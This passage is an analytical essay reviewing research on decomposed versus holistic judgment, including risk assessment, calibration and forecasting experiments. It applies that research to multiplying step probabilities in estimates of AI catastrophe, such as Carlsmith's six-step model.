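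The separate ratings produced more agreement between judges in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them and across all the sessions together. In a second study, with posters, separate ratings again produced more agreement, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. These results support the claim about consistency, at least for talks. They don't show that the judges who agreed had picked the better research.

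The NIH later had its reviewers score separate criteria and give an overall score as well. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, reports that the best-fitting weighted sum of the criterion scores correlated at .78 with the overall score. That sum accounts for about 61% of the variation in overall scores. The rest could be noise or could reflect merits and faults that the criteria miss.

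Having both kinds of score helped researchers study racial disparities in NIH funding. They found little evidence that the disparities arose when reviewers moved from the criterion scores to the overall score, because the criterion scores already accounted for them fully. They could find this out without knowing which projects would succeed. This is good evidence that separate scores make judgments easier to criticise, and it applies to AI better than the evidence about accuracy does. A critic of the 4% can likewise find out whether the dispute is about the 0.4 or the 0.1.

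Raters like separate ratings less than overall ones. *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments in which participants evaluated colleges described by four characteristics. The sum of their separate ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than their overall ratings did, as expected, since they had just rated those characteristics one by one. The paper also compared both kinds of rating with the choices the same people made between pairs of colleges, which is a better test. The separate ratings matched these choices better when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60.

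A third experiment, about job applicants, tested whether people like overall ratings because they make it easier to let in appealing considerations that shouldn't count. Participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant facts when they gave separate ratings, which fits that explanation. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings.

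### Judgment and scales in predicting violence

Forensic psychologists have tested a middle course between clinical and statistical prediction, called structured professional judgment, against recorded outcomes. An assessor rates an offender or patient on a fixed list of risk factors, then decides without a formula whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes the standard criticism that assessors still combine the information informally, the step Meehl thought people did badly.

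Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, reviewed 79 samples of convicted sexual offenders. They measured how far apart an assessment put the people who reoffended and the people who didn't, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For new sexual offences, the average results were:

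| How assessors chose the factors | How they combined them | Gap | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From past outcomes | By a rule | .70 | 55 |
| From theory | By a rule | .66 | 22 |
| From theory | By professional judgment | .42 | 5 |
| No fixed list | By professional judgment | .43 | 9 |

Structured judgment looks no better here than unstructured judgment, but the .42 leaves out one unusually successful study. Including it raises the figure to .57. With so few studies, the result was not significantly different from any of the others. The .66 supports the view that a rule can work without fitted weights, although the theorists who chose those factors could draw on extensive research about reoffending.

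In five studies, assessors rated a list of factors, and their ratings were used to produce both an overall judgment and a simple sum. The average gap was .93 for the judgment and .82 for the sum, a difference that could easily be chance. The sum did better in two of the five studies, both of which used students with little experience as assessors. The studies covered 375 cases in total, but two of them shared some offenders.

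Larger reviews of violence prediction also find little difference in accuracy between the two methods. Guy's 2008 dissertation, *Performance indicators of the structured professional judgment approach for assessing risk*, found no clear winner between structured judgment and actuarial scales in 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison. *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* pools 69 samples with 10,871 people. The chance that a randomly chosen person who was later violent had a higher final rating than one who wasn't is 70.1%, compared with 69.8% for the simple sum of the items. Among people with the same sum, a higher final rating was associated with about twice the odds of violence. As in Kahneman's interview, the judgment made after scoring the items was about as accurate as their sum and added some predictive information.

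Both kinds of structure have an advantage over none. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a review of 31 studies with 45,673 judgments, total scores on the tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgments did. All of this evidence favors writing down a fixed list and rating each item, but it is much less clear that the final step has to be a formula.

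These studies tested whether the assessments ranked people correctly by risk. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon point out that the designers of structured judgment guidelines had not tried to attach probabilities to their categories. Psychologists also chose the factors on the lists with reoffending in mind, and could drop any that proved useless. No one has tested a list of steps to an AI catastrophe in this way.

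### Precise numbers and the trust they attract

A figure of 4% may look more reliable than a vague opinion when it isn't. In violence assessment, the gap between apparent and actual reliability can be large even when researchers have thousands of outcomes. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2012 review of 24,827 people, in which only 41% of those classed as high risk by tools for violent offending went on to commit a violent offence. The university's overview also warns that a person whose score corresponds to a 40% reoffending rate in the group the tool's designers studied need not have a 40% chance of reoffending, because treatment, supervision and local crime rates differ.

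An offender's exact score also depends partly on which scale the psychologist happened to use. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon report that different actuarial scales rank the same offenders differently, and that no scale is clearly the most accurate. Similarly, two forecasters with similar beliefs can arrive at different overall probabilities if they divide the path to an AI catastrophe into different steps, and they have no outcome data comparable to reoffending records for testing which division works better.

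Defenders of explicit numbers answer that words can mislead too. At the venture capital firm, a written comment that a company's management was "strong" could be read as praise or as a veiled doubt, depending on what the reader already thought of the company. A numerical rating removed some of that ambiguity. A forecaster can also show how uncertain she is about each part. If she would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.5 for the first step and from 0.05 to 0.2 for the second, the product could be as low as 1.5% or as high as 10%. She can publish that range, and readers can see that most of its width comes from the second step. Her overall impression of 15% is just as exact a number, but it doesn't show how uncertain she is or which step the uncertainty comes from.

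People do not always defer to scores, either. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' experiment largely ignored theirs, and the baseball fans in Arkes's experiment overrode a rule they would have done better to follow. But these people had their own opinions about the cases. A newspaper reader who sees an estimate of AI risk may have much less to weigh it against.

Kahneman's more serious worry was that people choose the parts to fit a conclusion they already hold. Annie Duke, who interviewed him for the podcast, suggested that a forecast only makes explicit a probability that is already part of someone's intuition. He replied that "being explicit is not sufficient", because people often decide first and then produce reasons to match. Suppose the forecaster starts with her impression of 15% and gives the first step a probability of 0.4. If she then gives the second step about 0.4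 too, the product is 16%, which seems to confirm her impression. The calculation adds no evidence, but a reader would take it for independent support.

The protocol's remedy is to judge the parts before forming a view of the whole, and to give different parts to people who don't know one another's answers. AI researchers who have already announced an overall probability can no longer judge the parts first, but they could ask colleagues who have never given one to judge them.

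## Ranking many cases and estimating one probability

A forecaster who multiplies her colleagues' judgments of the parts gets one probability for one event. Formulas became known for doing well at a different task. A formula for parole or admissions gives each person a score, and researchers mostly check whether people with higher scores had better outcomes than people with lower ones.

### What correlation leaves out

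Suppose a formula always predicts half the true probability. It sorts 300 parolees into three groups of 100 and gives the groups a 5%, 15% and 30% chance of violating parole, when the true rates are 10%, 30% and 60%. The groups are in the right order, and the formula's validity is the same as if it predicted the true rates, because halving every prediction leaves the correlation with outcomes unchanged. The Brier score does reflect the error: it is .218 for this formula and .180 for one that predicts the true rates. Giving all 300 parolees the overall rate of 33% would score .222, only slightly worse than the formula.

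In medical statistics, discrimination is the ability to rank people correctly by risk. Statisticians usually measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease had a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of .776 and QRISK2 had .771, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%, NICE Framingham selects 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 selects 110.

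Researchers often test only a model's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks cases by risk. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a review of formulas for predicting death from a parasitic disease, found discrimination figures for every model but could check calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, for only one risk score. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends checking discrimination, calibration and whether a model leads to better decisions.

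Correcting the overall level of a formula's predictions requires data on actual outcomes. Researchers built a formula for coronary artery disease from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When others tried it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predictions were too high overall and too extreme, and they corrected it by re-estimating its weights from the Innsbruck results. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise check of calibration, whereas there have been no cases of AI catastrophe.

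Burgess's tally also needed outcome data. A total of 16 favourable factors became a probability forecast only when he counted how many men with such totals had failed on parole. Equal weights can rank applicants without outcome data, but turning an applicant's total into a chance of success requires it. Some of the studies in Grove's review counted correct yes-or-no predictions. That measure depends a little more on the level of the estimates, since a formula whose estimates are too low will put too many people below the cut-off, but 51% and 99% still count as the same prediction.

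### Dawes's defence of correlation

In 1978 Remus and Jenicke objected that correlation was the wrong test for Dawes's formulas, because it ignores how serious different mistakes are, such as refusing a qualified student and admitting a marginal one. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes answered that a graduate school has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants who will come, so it needs only a good ranking. He thought most social choices were like this, including the choice of students, bullets and airport sites.

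Dawes was right about admissions. A school with 20 places admits the same 20 people whether the formula predicts grades correctly or half a point too low for everyone. His answer about psychiatric diagnosis is weaker. Remus and Jenicke had said there must be a cost to mistaking a neurotic patient for a psychotic one. Dawes replied that they had not specified any costs, and that he saw no reason to think clinicians would beat the formulas if they did. His point about clinicians is fair, since a formula's poor calibration doesn't make the clinician's any better. But a psychiatrist, who has no fixed number of places to fill, has to decide whether this patient's chance of psychosis is high enough to justify a drug with serious side effects, and for that she needs the probability itself.

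The forecaster's estimate is meant to inform the kind of decision the psychiatrist makes. Suppose a government could prevent an AI catastrophe with a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the catastrophe would. To minimize expected cost, it should pay for the precaution if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. It would therefore pay if it used the forecaster's overall impression of 15%, but not if it used her decomposed estimate of 4%.

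A high correlation doesn't show that a formula has the right form. Birnbaum (1973) warned that incorrect models can correlate highly with data, citing the ellipse experiment, where the plain sum was not the true rule. Birnbaum also criticised researchers for choosing between additive and multiplicative models of judgment by seeing which correlated better. Adding probabilities might rank a set of scenarios in nearly the same order as multiplying them, but six probabilities of .7 multiply to about .12 and add up to 4.2, which can't be a probability.

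### Errors in sums and products

Dawes's formulas can work with wrong weights because an error in one part of a sum has a smaller effect on the total. If a candidate deserves the same rating on six qualities and a judge rates one of them 20% too high, the total is about 3% too high. If the judge rates all six 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high, but the ranking doesn't change if the judge overrates every candidate by the same percentage.

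Overestimating one factor in a product by 20% makes the whole product 20% too high. Suppose an event requires six steps, each with a true probability of .7, so its true probability is about 12%. A forecaster who overestimates each step by 20% uses .84 and gets 35%, three times the true probability. If she underestimates each step by 20%, she uses .56 and gets 3%, about a quarter of the true probability.

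Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The table shows what happens if each of the six judgments is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low, independently of the others.

| Steps judged too high | Steps judged too low | Result, as a multiple of the truth | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.99 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.99 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.59 | 23% |
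| 1 | 5 | 0.39 | 9% |
| 0 | 6 | 0.26 | 2% |

About 78% of the time the result is between 0.59 and 1.33 times the truth. If the errors come from a general leaning, such as a gloomy view of technology or a distrust of dramatic predictions, they all go the same way, so only the top and bottom rows can occur. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, a shared error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent errors typically grow with the square root of that number. Six steps therefore multiply a shared error by six and independent ones by about 2.4. Averaging many forecasters' answers removes the independent errors but not any leaning they share.

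Environmental risk analysts call this problem compounded conservatism. They often estimate a person's exposure to a poison by multiplying quantities such as its concentration in the soil and the years the person spends nearby, and they may choose a cautiously high value for each. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, points out that the result is then more extreme than any of the inputs. For example, if the logarithms of six independent inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and an analyst uses a value for each that only 5% of cases exceed, then only about 3 cases in 100,000 exceed the product. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency distorted the agency's cleanup targets for contaminated sites, because the prescribed methods and exposure values missed the intended level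 of risk. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, says that such concerns led researchers to simulate the whole range of possible values.

The effect of a forecaster's bias also depends on how she lays out the problem. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which a disaster requires several conditions together from models in which any one of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith's model of AI risk is of the first kind, and the AI researcher Nate Soares has proposed one of the second. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities can end up with an estimate that is far too low in the first kind of model and far too high in the second. If six necessary steps each have a true chance of 95%, the disaster has a 74% chance, but if she says 80% for each, she gets 26%. If there are instead six independent routes to disaster,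 each with a true chance of 2%, the total is 11%, but if she says 10% for each, she gets 47%.

Critics of long chains call the underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. In response to comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that his six steps raised the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he added an appendix that restates the argument in fewer steps. He also pointed out that a forecaster who doesn't split a claim may overlook how many things have to be true for it to hold. That is a good reason to list the steps, but listing them doesn't reduce the error in the product of their probabilities.

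### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the right answer only if each number after the first is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe this as the conventional way to model several uncertain quantities together. Estimating these chances is hard because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which several things she may think unlikely have happened, and work out what else would be true there.

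Suppose there is an even chance that the methods for controlling AI systems turn out to be weak. If they are weak, each of six steps to catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if they are strong, each has a 20% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance. A forecaster who multiplies those figures gets .5⁶, or 1.6%. The true figure is:

½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = 0.131

This is 13%, about eight times as high. The correct numbers to multiply are .5, .68, .76 and so on, rising almost to .8, because each step that happens is more evidence that the methods are weak. Dependence can also make the product of the separate figures too high. For example, if an early accident frightens governments into acting, the later steps become less likely.

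Dependence between measures does less harm when they are added. When ballistics experts rated bullets on three measures for the Denver police, their ratings for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost interchangeable, since both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Giving the three measures equal weight therefore counted much the same thing twice. This amounts to using the wrong weights, which does little harm in a sum.

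### Medians and products

Groups of forecasters raise a further problem. Organisers commonly report the median answer, the one in the middle, because a few wild answers hardly affect it. But the medians for the separate steps don't multiply to the group's median for the whole. Suppose three people judge three steps, and each is confident about a different one:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
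|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

All three people think the event has a 3.6% chance, but the product of the median estimates for each step is 0.8%. The product of the medians can also be higher than everyone's estimate. If each person gives .1 to a different step and .9 to the other two, they all arrive at 8%, but the product of the medians is 73%.

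This sort of gap appeared when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, to judge Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their overall probability of catastrophe was 1%, while multiplying their medians for the steps gives about 0.2%. Some of the gap may instead have arisen because individual forecasters gave overall figures that didn't match their own steps. In the survey, they were asked to check for this and warned that they might have failed to take the earlier steps as given.

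In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the chance of an AI catastrophe if developers build artificial general intelligence, and for the chance of each of six steps based on Carlsmith's. On average, they put the overall chance at 23.2%. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Bates then drew one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%.

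Bates explains the low figure by showing that high and low answers don't cancel out when probabilities are multiplied. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give about 1%, and even a sixth draw of 100% can't raise it. That is correct, but it doesn't show that 1.6% is the best estimate of the risk. When the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products should be about the same as the product of the averages, so 18.7% and 1.6% are largely two summaries of the same simulation. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0% or 20% should bet as if it were 10%, the ordinary average, whereas the geometric mean would be zero. Bates accepts that readers could dispute which average gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the finding that low-risk results are common.

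Drawing each answer from a different person also removes any correlation between one person's answers, and Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose half the respondents gave .9 to every step and the other half gave .3. Multiplying each person's own answers would give 53% for the first half and 0.07% for the second, an average of 27%. Mixing their answers at random would lower the average to about 5%.

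The same 42 people's answers therefore give 1.6%, 18.7% or 23.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. In Dawes's data, almost any weights with the right signs did at least as well as the judges, so a committee didn't need to choose its rule carefully. The choice does matter for a forecaster who multiplies probabilities, and she has no outcomes against which to test the rules.

### Judgments as inputs

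Most of the predictors in Dawes's examples were test scores, grades and financial ratios, but some studies did use judgments:

| Study | What people judged | What researchers compared the results with |
|---|---|---|
| Wittman's electroshock scale | Patients' history and character | Improvement after treatment |
| Einhorn's pathologists | Nine features of biopsy slides | Survival |
| Kahneman's army interview | Six traits of recruits | Reports on their performance |
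| Yu and Kuncel's consultants | Seven qualities of job candidates | Supervisors' ratings |
| Denver ballistics experts | How likely each bullet was to stop or injure someone | Nothing |

So mechanical combination can also work on judges' ratings, not just on hard data. In the rows with outcomes, though, the judges were rating a person or a slide they could examine. They also rated many cases on the same scale, so a judge who rated every case a point too high would still have put them in the same order. When a forecaster judges a single event, a similar habit makes her estimate too high.

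Hakeem's parole table is a better precedent because one of its inputs was a forecast, the prison experts' prognosis for each man. Hakeem gave the prognosis a numerical meaning by looking up how many of the men with a favourable one had completed parole. Someone forecasting AI risk has to supply that kind of figure herself.

The Denver experts' situation was closest to hers, since they rated how likely things were. But the city wanted to choose the best bullet, which it could do without knowing exactly how often any of them would kill.

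### Comparing policies

People who build models of AI risk can make a similar reply, because they often want to rank policies by how much they would reduce the risk. If a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, a policy that halves one probability and leaves the others unchanged halves the product, whatever the other probabilities are.

Suppose one policy would cut the probability of the forecaster's first step from .4 to .3, and another would cut the probability of her second from .1 to .05. The first policy lowers her estimate of the risk from 4% to 3%, and the second lowers it to 2%. Now suppose the true probabilities are .8 and .2, so the risk is really 16%, four times her estimate. If the policies have the same proportional effects, the first lowers the risk to 12% and the second to 8%, so the second still reduces it more.

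Meehl's finding gives some support for using a model to compare AI policies. If people weigh several considerations inconsistently, a written rule that treats every policy alike should help them, as similar rules helped admissions committees compare applicants. The support is indirect, because no one has recorded how a set of AI policies turned out. The forecaster also has to judge how much each policy would change each step, and errors in those judgments don't cancel out when the policies are compared.

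A route to catastrophe that the forecaster left out of her model can reverse her ranking of the policies. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in another way, which has a 10% chance of happening. For simplicity, suppose also that the two catastrophes can't both happen, so their chances add. If the policy aimed at her first step would also halve this other risk, the total risk under that policy is 3% + 5%, or 8%. Under the policy she preferred, it is 2% + 10%, or 12%.

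A government also can't use a ranking to decide how much to spend. By her figures, the better policy reduces the risk by two percentage points, but the true reduction is eight. The government needs the correct figure to decide whether to fund that policy or spend the money on preventing pandemics instead.

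## Experiments on splitting an estimate into parts

The comparisons between experts and formulas provide little evidence about whether forecasters are more accurate when they split a question into parts. Psychologists have tested that directly since the 1970s, mostly with questions whose answers can be looked up in an almanac. One group answers the whole question. Another group answers questions about its parts, and the researchers multiply those answers together. The researchers then compare both groups' results with the true figure.

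### Film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five estimation questions. The easiest was how many families lived in the United States in 1970. The hardest was how many postcards a radio station received when it held a contest asking Philadelphia's high schools to send in as many as they could, handwritten with the words "Carefree Sugarless Gum". Half of each class got the questions whole, and half got them split into parts. For the postcards, the parts were the population of greater Philadelphia, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent.

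The question about Polaroid film shows how the method works. Students had to say how many packs of colour film Americans used in 1970. Suppose a student working through the parts makes these guesses:

| Part | Guess | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| People in the US | 200 million | 200 million people |
| People per family | 4 | 50 million families |
| Families with a camera | 80% | 40 million |
| Camera owners with a Polaroid | 20% | 8 million |
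| Packs used per Polaroid owner | 5 | 40 million packs |
| Share of packs that were colour | 75% | 30 million colour packs |

The true figure was 51 million. Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the larger number by the smaller, so this student's error ratio is 51/30, or 1.7. A perfect answer scores 1, and a student who guessed 5 million without splitting the estimate would score about 10. Splitting the estimate also lets someone else correct it. There were 57 million families, and using that number instead of 50 million raises the result to 34 million and cuts the error ratio to 1.5.

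The guesses in the table are invented, but the gain is of the kind the experiment found. These are the median error ratios for the second of its three groups, with 25 students answering each way:

| Question | True answer | Asked whole | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 |
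| Pounds of tobacco grown | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards | 66.5 million | 831.3 | 147.8 |

Across the three groups, estimates built from parts were more accurate than direct estimates in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and were very slightly worse in one. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. Splitting was especially good at preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the students who guessed directly were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who worked through the parts. As Armstrong and colleagues had predicted, the gain was greatest where people knew least. The gain was also erratic. The median error for tobacco among students who answered directly was 103 in one group and 9 in another.

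Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the parts without knowing the answers. They picked parts that people knew something about and, wherever possible, used percentages, which can't exceed 100. On two of the questions, 11 students who devised their own parts did worse than 11 who received ready-made ones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### When splitting makes the answer worse

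Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the method was less reliable than the early results had suggested. They began with two earlier experiments, the one on film and postcards and a similar one from 1988. In the 1988 experiment, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 on six questions where the answers were very large and people's estimates varied widely. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians or marriages, it raised the error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

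They then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten new questions, six with answers in the millions or more and four with answers no larger than a few thousand. The table gives the average error ratio for each.

| What people estimated | True figure | Asked whole | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
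| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
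| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were too small to rule out chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as about twentyfold, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them, the natural way to compare ratios, gives about fourfold. By the same measure, splitting made the typical answer to the four small questions about one and a half times as wrong.

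Their explanation is that people have no feel for very large numbers and shrink them to something that sounds reasonable. For example, the 1975 article, as originally printed, gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, a thousand times too many, and later papers in their field repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. Splitting an estimate lets people avoid thinking about such numbers, but this doesn't help with the number of presidents, which most people can guess fairly well.

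The spread of the answers suggests that some of the improvement came from a general push upwards that happened to be in the right direction. In eight of the ten problems, splitting moved the whole middle half of the answers upwards. For car accidents, that range went from 100,000–1.5 million to 1.2 million–63 million, which included the true figure of 24 million. For Argentine immigrants, it went from 2,000–20,000 to 4,000–550,000, which no longer included the true figure of 2,800. The immigrants are about 0.001% of the US population, and people probably have as little feel for a share that small as for a number in the billions. For shoes and trousers, most of the split answers were too high, whereas many of the direct ones had been too low.

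Splitting also did not bring more answers close to the truth. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 11% did. People who answered in parts expected 33%, and 9% did, so they were a little less overconfident.

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work. People must find the whole quantity hard to estimate, be able to estimate the parts with smaller proportional errors than the whole, and not tend to err in the same direction across the parts. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, keeps these conditions and adds that forecasters should make several estimates where they can and combine them.

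It isn't obvious that an estimate of AI catastrophe meets any of the three conditions. The answer and its parts are all probabilities between 0 and 1, so splitting can't spare the forecaster from handling an unmanageably large number, as it did for the students guessing pounds of tobacco. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that tiny numbers can be extreme too, such as the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. They expected people to overestimate such numbers, but none of their ten problems tested this. A forecaster who thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was about one in a million would be estimating a number of this kind, but one choosing between 4% and 15% would not.

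The second condition can be checked without waiting for any outcome. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest having about 20 people answer both the whole question and its parts, and not splitting the question if they disagree more about the parts. Anyone could run this test on the steps to an AI catastrophe, but it can't detect a bias that all 20 people share.

Splitting has worked better where there are past data on each part. Edmundson found in 1990 that people forecasting a series of figures did better when they estimated its trend, its seasonal swings and its random movement separately. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested a method that separates influences pushing a series in different directions. Road deaths, for example, depend on how far people drive, which has tended to grow, and on deaths per mile, which have tended to fall. They used twelve yearly series,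 including airline revenues and highway safety data. Splitting cut the forecasting error by more than half in the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for the method, and made little difference in the other three. Forecasters can extend decades of records for each part of a series like this, but they have no such records for a step in an AI risk estimate such as "the system seeks power".

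### From quantities to probabilities

Most decision analysts who split questions want to know how sure to be, as well as a best guess. In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people to state a range for each uncertain almanac quantity, including a value that the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding and one that it had only a 1% chance of falling below. One group gave ranges for the quantity itself, a second for parts the experimenters chose, and a third for parts its members chose. Formulas then combined the parts.

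Neither form of splitting significantly improved the accuracy of people's middle estimates or the calibration of their ranges, and it made no difference who had chosen the parts. But splitting changed the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and many true values were above the level they had given a 1% chance of being exceeded. People who answered in parts tended to guess too high, and many true values were below the bottom of their range. Splitting also pushed estimates upward in MacGregor and Armstrong's data, but here the push was large enough to replace one bias with another that was about as harmful.

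The result also weakens the advice to split a question whenever the parts feel easier. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion's participants rated the parts easier to estimate than the whole, and the experimenters gave them the US population, but splitting the question did not make their estimates more accurate.

Splitting an estimate into parts also doesn't seem to fix ranges that are too narrow. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports that when people estimated how long programming work would take, nearly half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% at either end of their ranges, where only about 2% should have fallen. Breaking the work into smaller tasks didn't help, and neither did training or changing the wording of the questions. A procedure that got people to think up generous upper and lower limits did help. A forecaster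 who publishes a range for each step of an AI estimate should likewise expect her ranges to be too narrow, and multiplying their ends together won't widen the overall range enough to correct for this.

The experiment closest to an AI risk estimate dealt with the probability that several things would all happen. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people to forecast real events, some of them compound, such as a party winning an election and its leader then staying in office. For the compound events, people gave an overall probability, the probability of one event, and the probability of the other if the first happened. The researchers multiplied the last two to get a second estimate of the overall probability.

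The products were no better calibrated than the direct forecasts, and no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Wright and colleagues concluded that people may as well judge complicated compound events whole. They had also expected people whose probabilities were logically consistent to forecast more accurately, but found that consistency and accuracy were not closely related. This matters for the case for splitting as a discipline, because a forecaster whose steps multiply exactly to her overall figure has shown that she is consistent, and in this experiment consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. But the study had only 36 participants, all untrained, so it can't exclude a modest benefit for experts or for longer chains.

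### A split that does reduce noise

Another way of splitting a probability has done better. Instead of listing steps that must all happen, a forecaster picks a related event, judges the main question once on the assumption that the event happens and once on the assumption that it doesn't, and weights the two answers by how likely the event is. For an outdoor concert that might make a profit:

P(profit) = P(dry) × P(profit, given dry) + P(rain) × P(profit, given rain)

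If there is a 50% chance of rain, and the organiser gives the concert a 70% chance of profit on a dry day and 30% on a wet one, the overall chance of profit is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 50%.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer worked out in 1988, in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, how the random error in a split estimate depends on the properties of the parts, and compared it with the error of a direct estimate. The concert shows why there can be a gain. Suppose that any probability the organiser states wobbles from day to day by about 10 percentage points. Let w be the chance of a dry day, a the chance of profit if it is dry and b the chance if it rains. If the wobbles are independent, the squared error of the combined estimate is approximately:

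0.1² × [w² + (1 − w)² + (a − b)²]

With w at 0.5, a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, the bracket comes to 0.66 and the error to about 8 points, compared with 10 for a direct guess. The gain comes from averaging two separate judgments of the main question. Error in the organiser's estimate of the weather offsets part of that gain, and the offset grows with the gap between a and b. If the concert has a 90% chance of profit when dry and 10% when wet, the error rises to nearly 11 points, and she would have done better to guess directly. She also gains little if one of the two kinds of weather is almost certain, because nearly all the weight then falls on one judgment.

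Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested this kind of split on graduate business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). The students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event, and answered the same questionnaire again later. The split answers changed less and were more accurate, by a score of the same family as the Brier score. The paper's explanation is that combining several judgments evens out random error and pulls probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100% toward the middle.

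This is the best evidence that splitting improves probability estimates, and its results can be checked against known answers. It applies poorly to a chain of steps, though a chain is formally a case of the same equation. In the forecaster's two-step estimate, the chance of takeover by that route is zero if nobody builds the dangerous system. One of the two probabilities being averaged is therefore fixed, and she judges the main question only once, so she has no second judgment whose error could offset the first. If her 40% and her 10% each vary by 10 points, the product varies by about 4 points, which is as large as the product itself.

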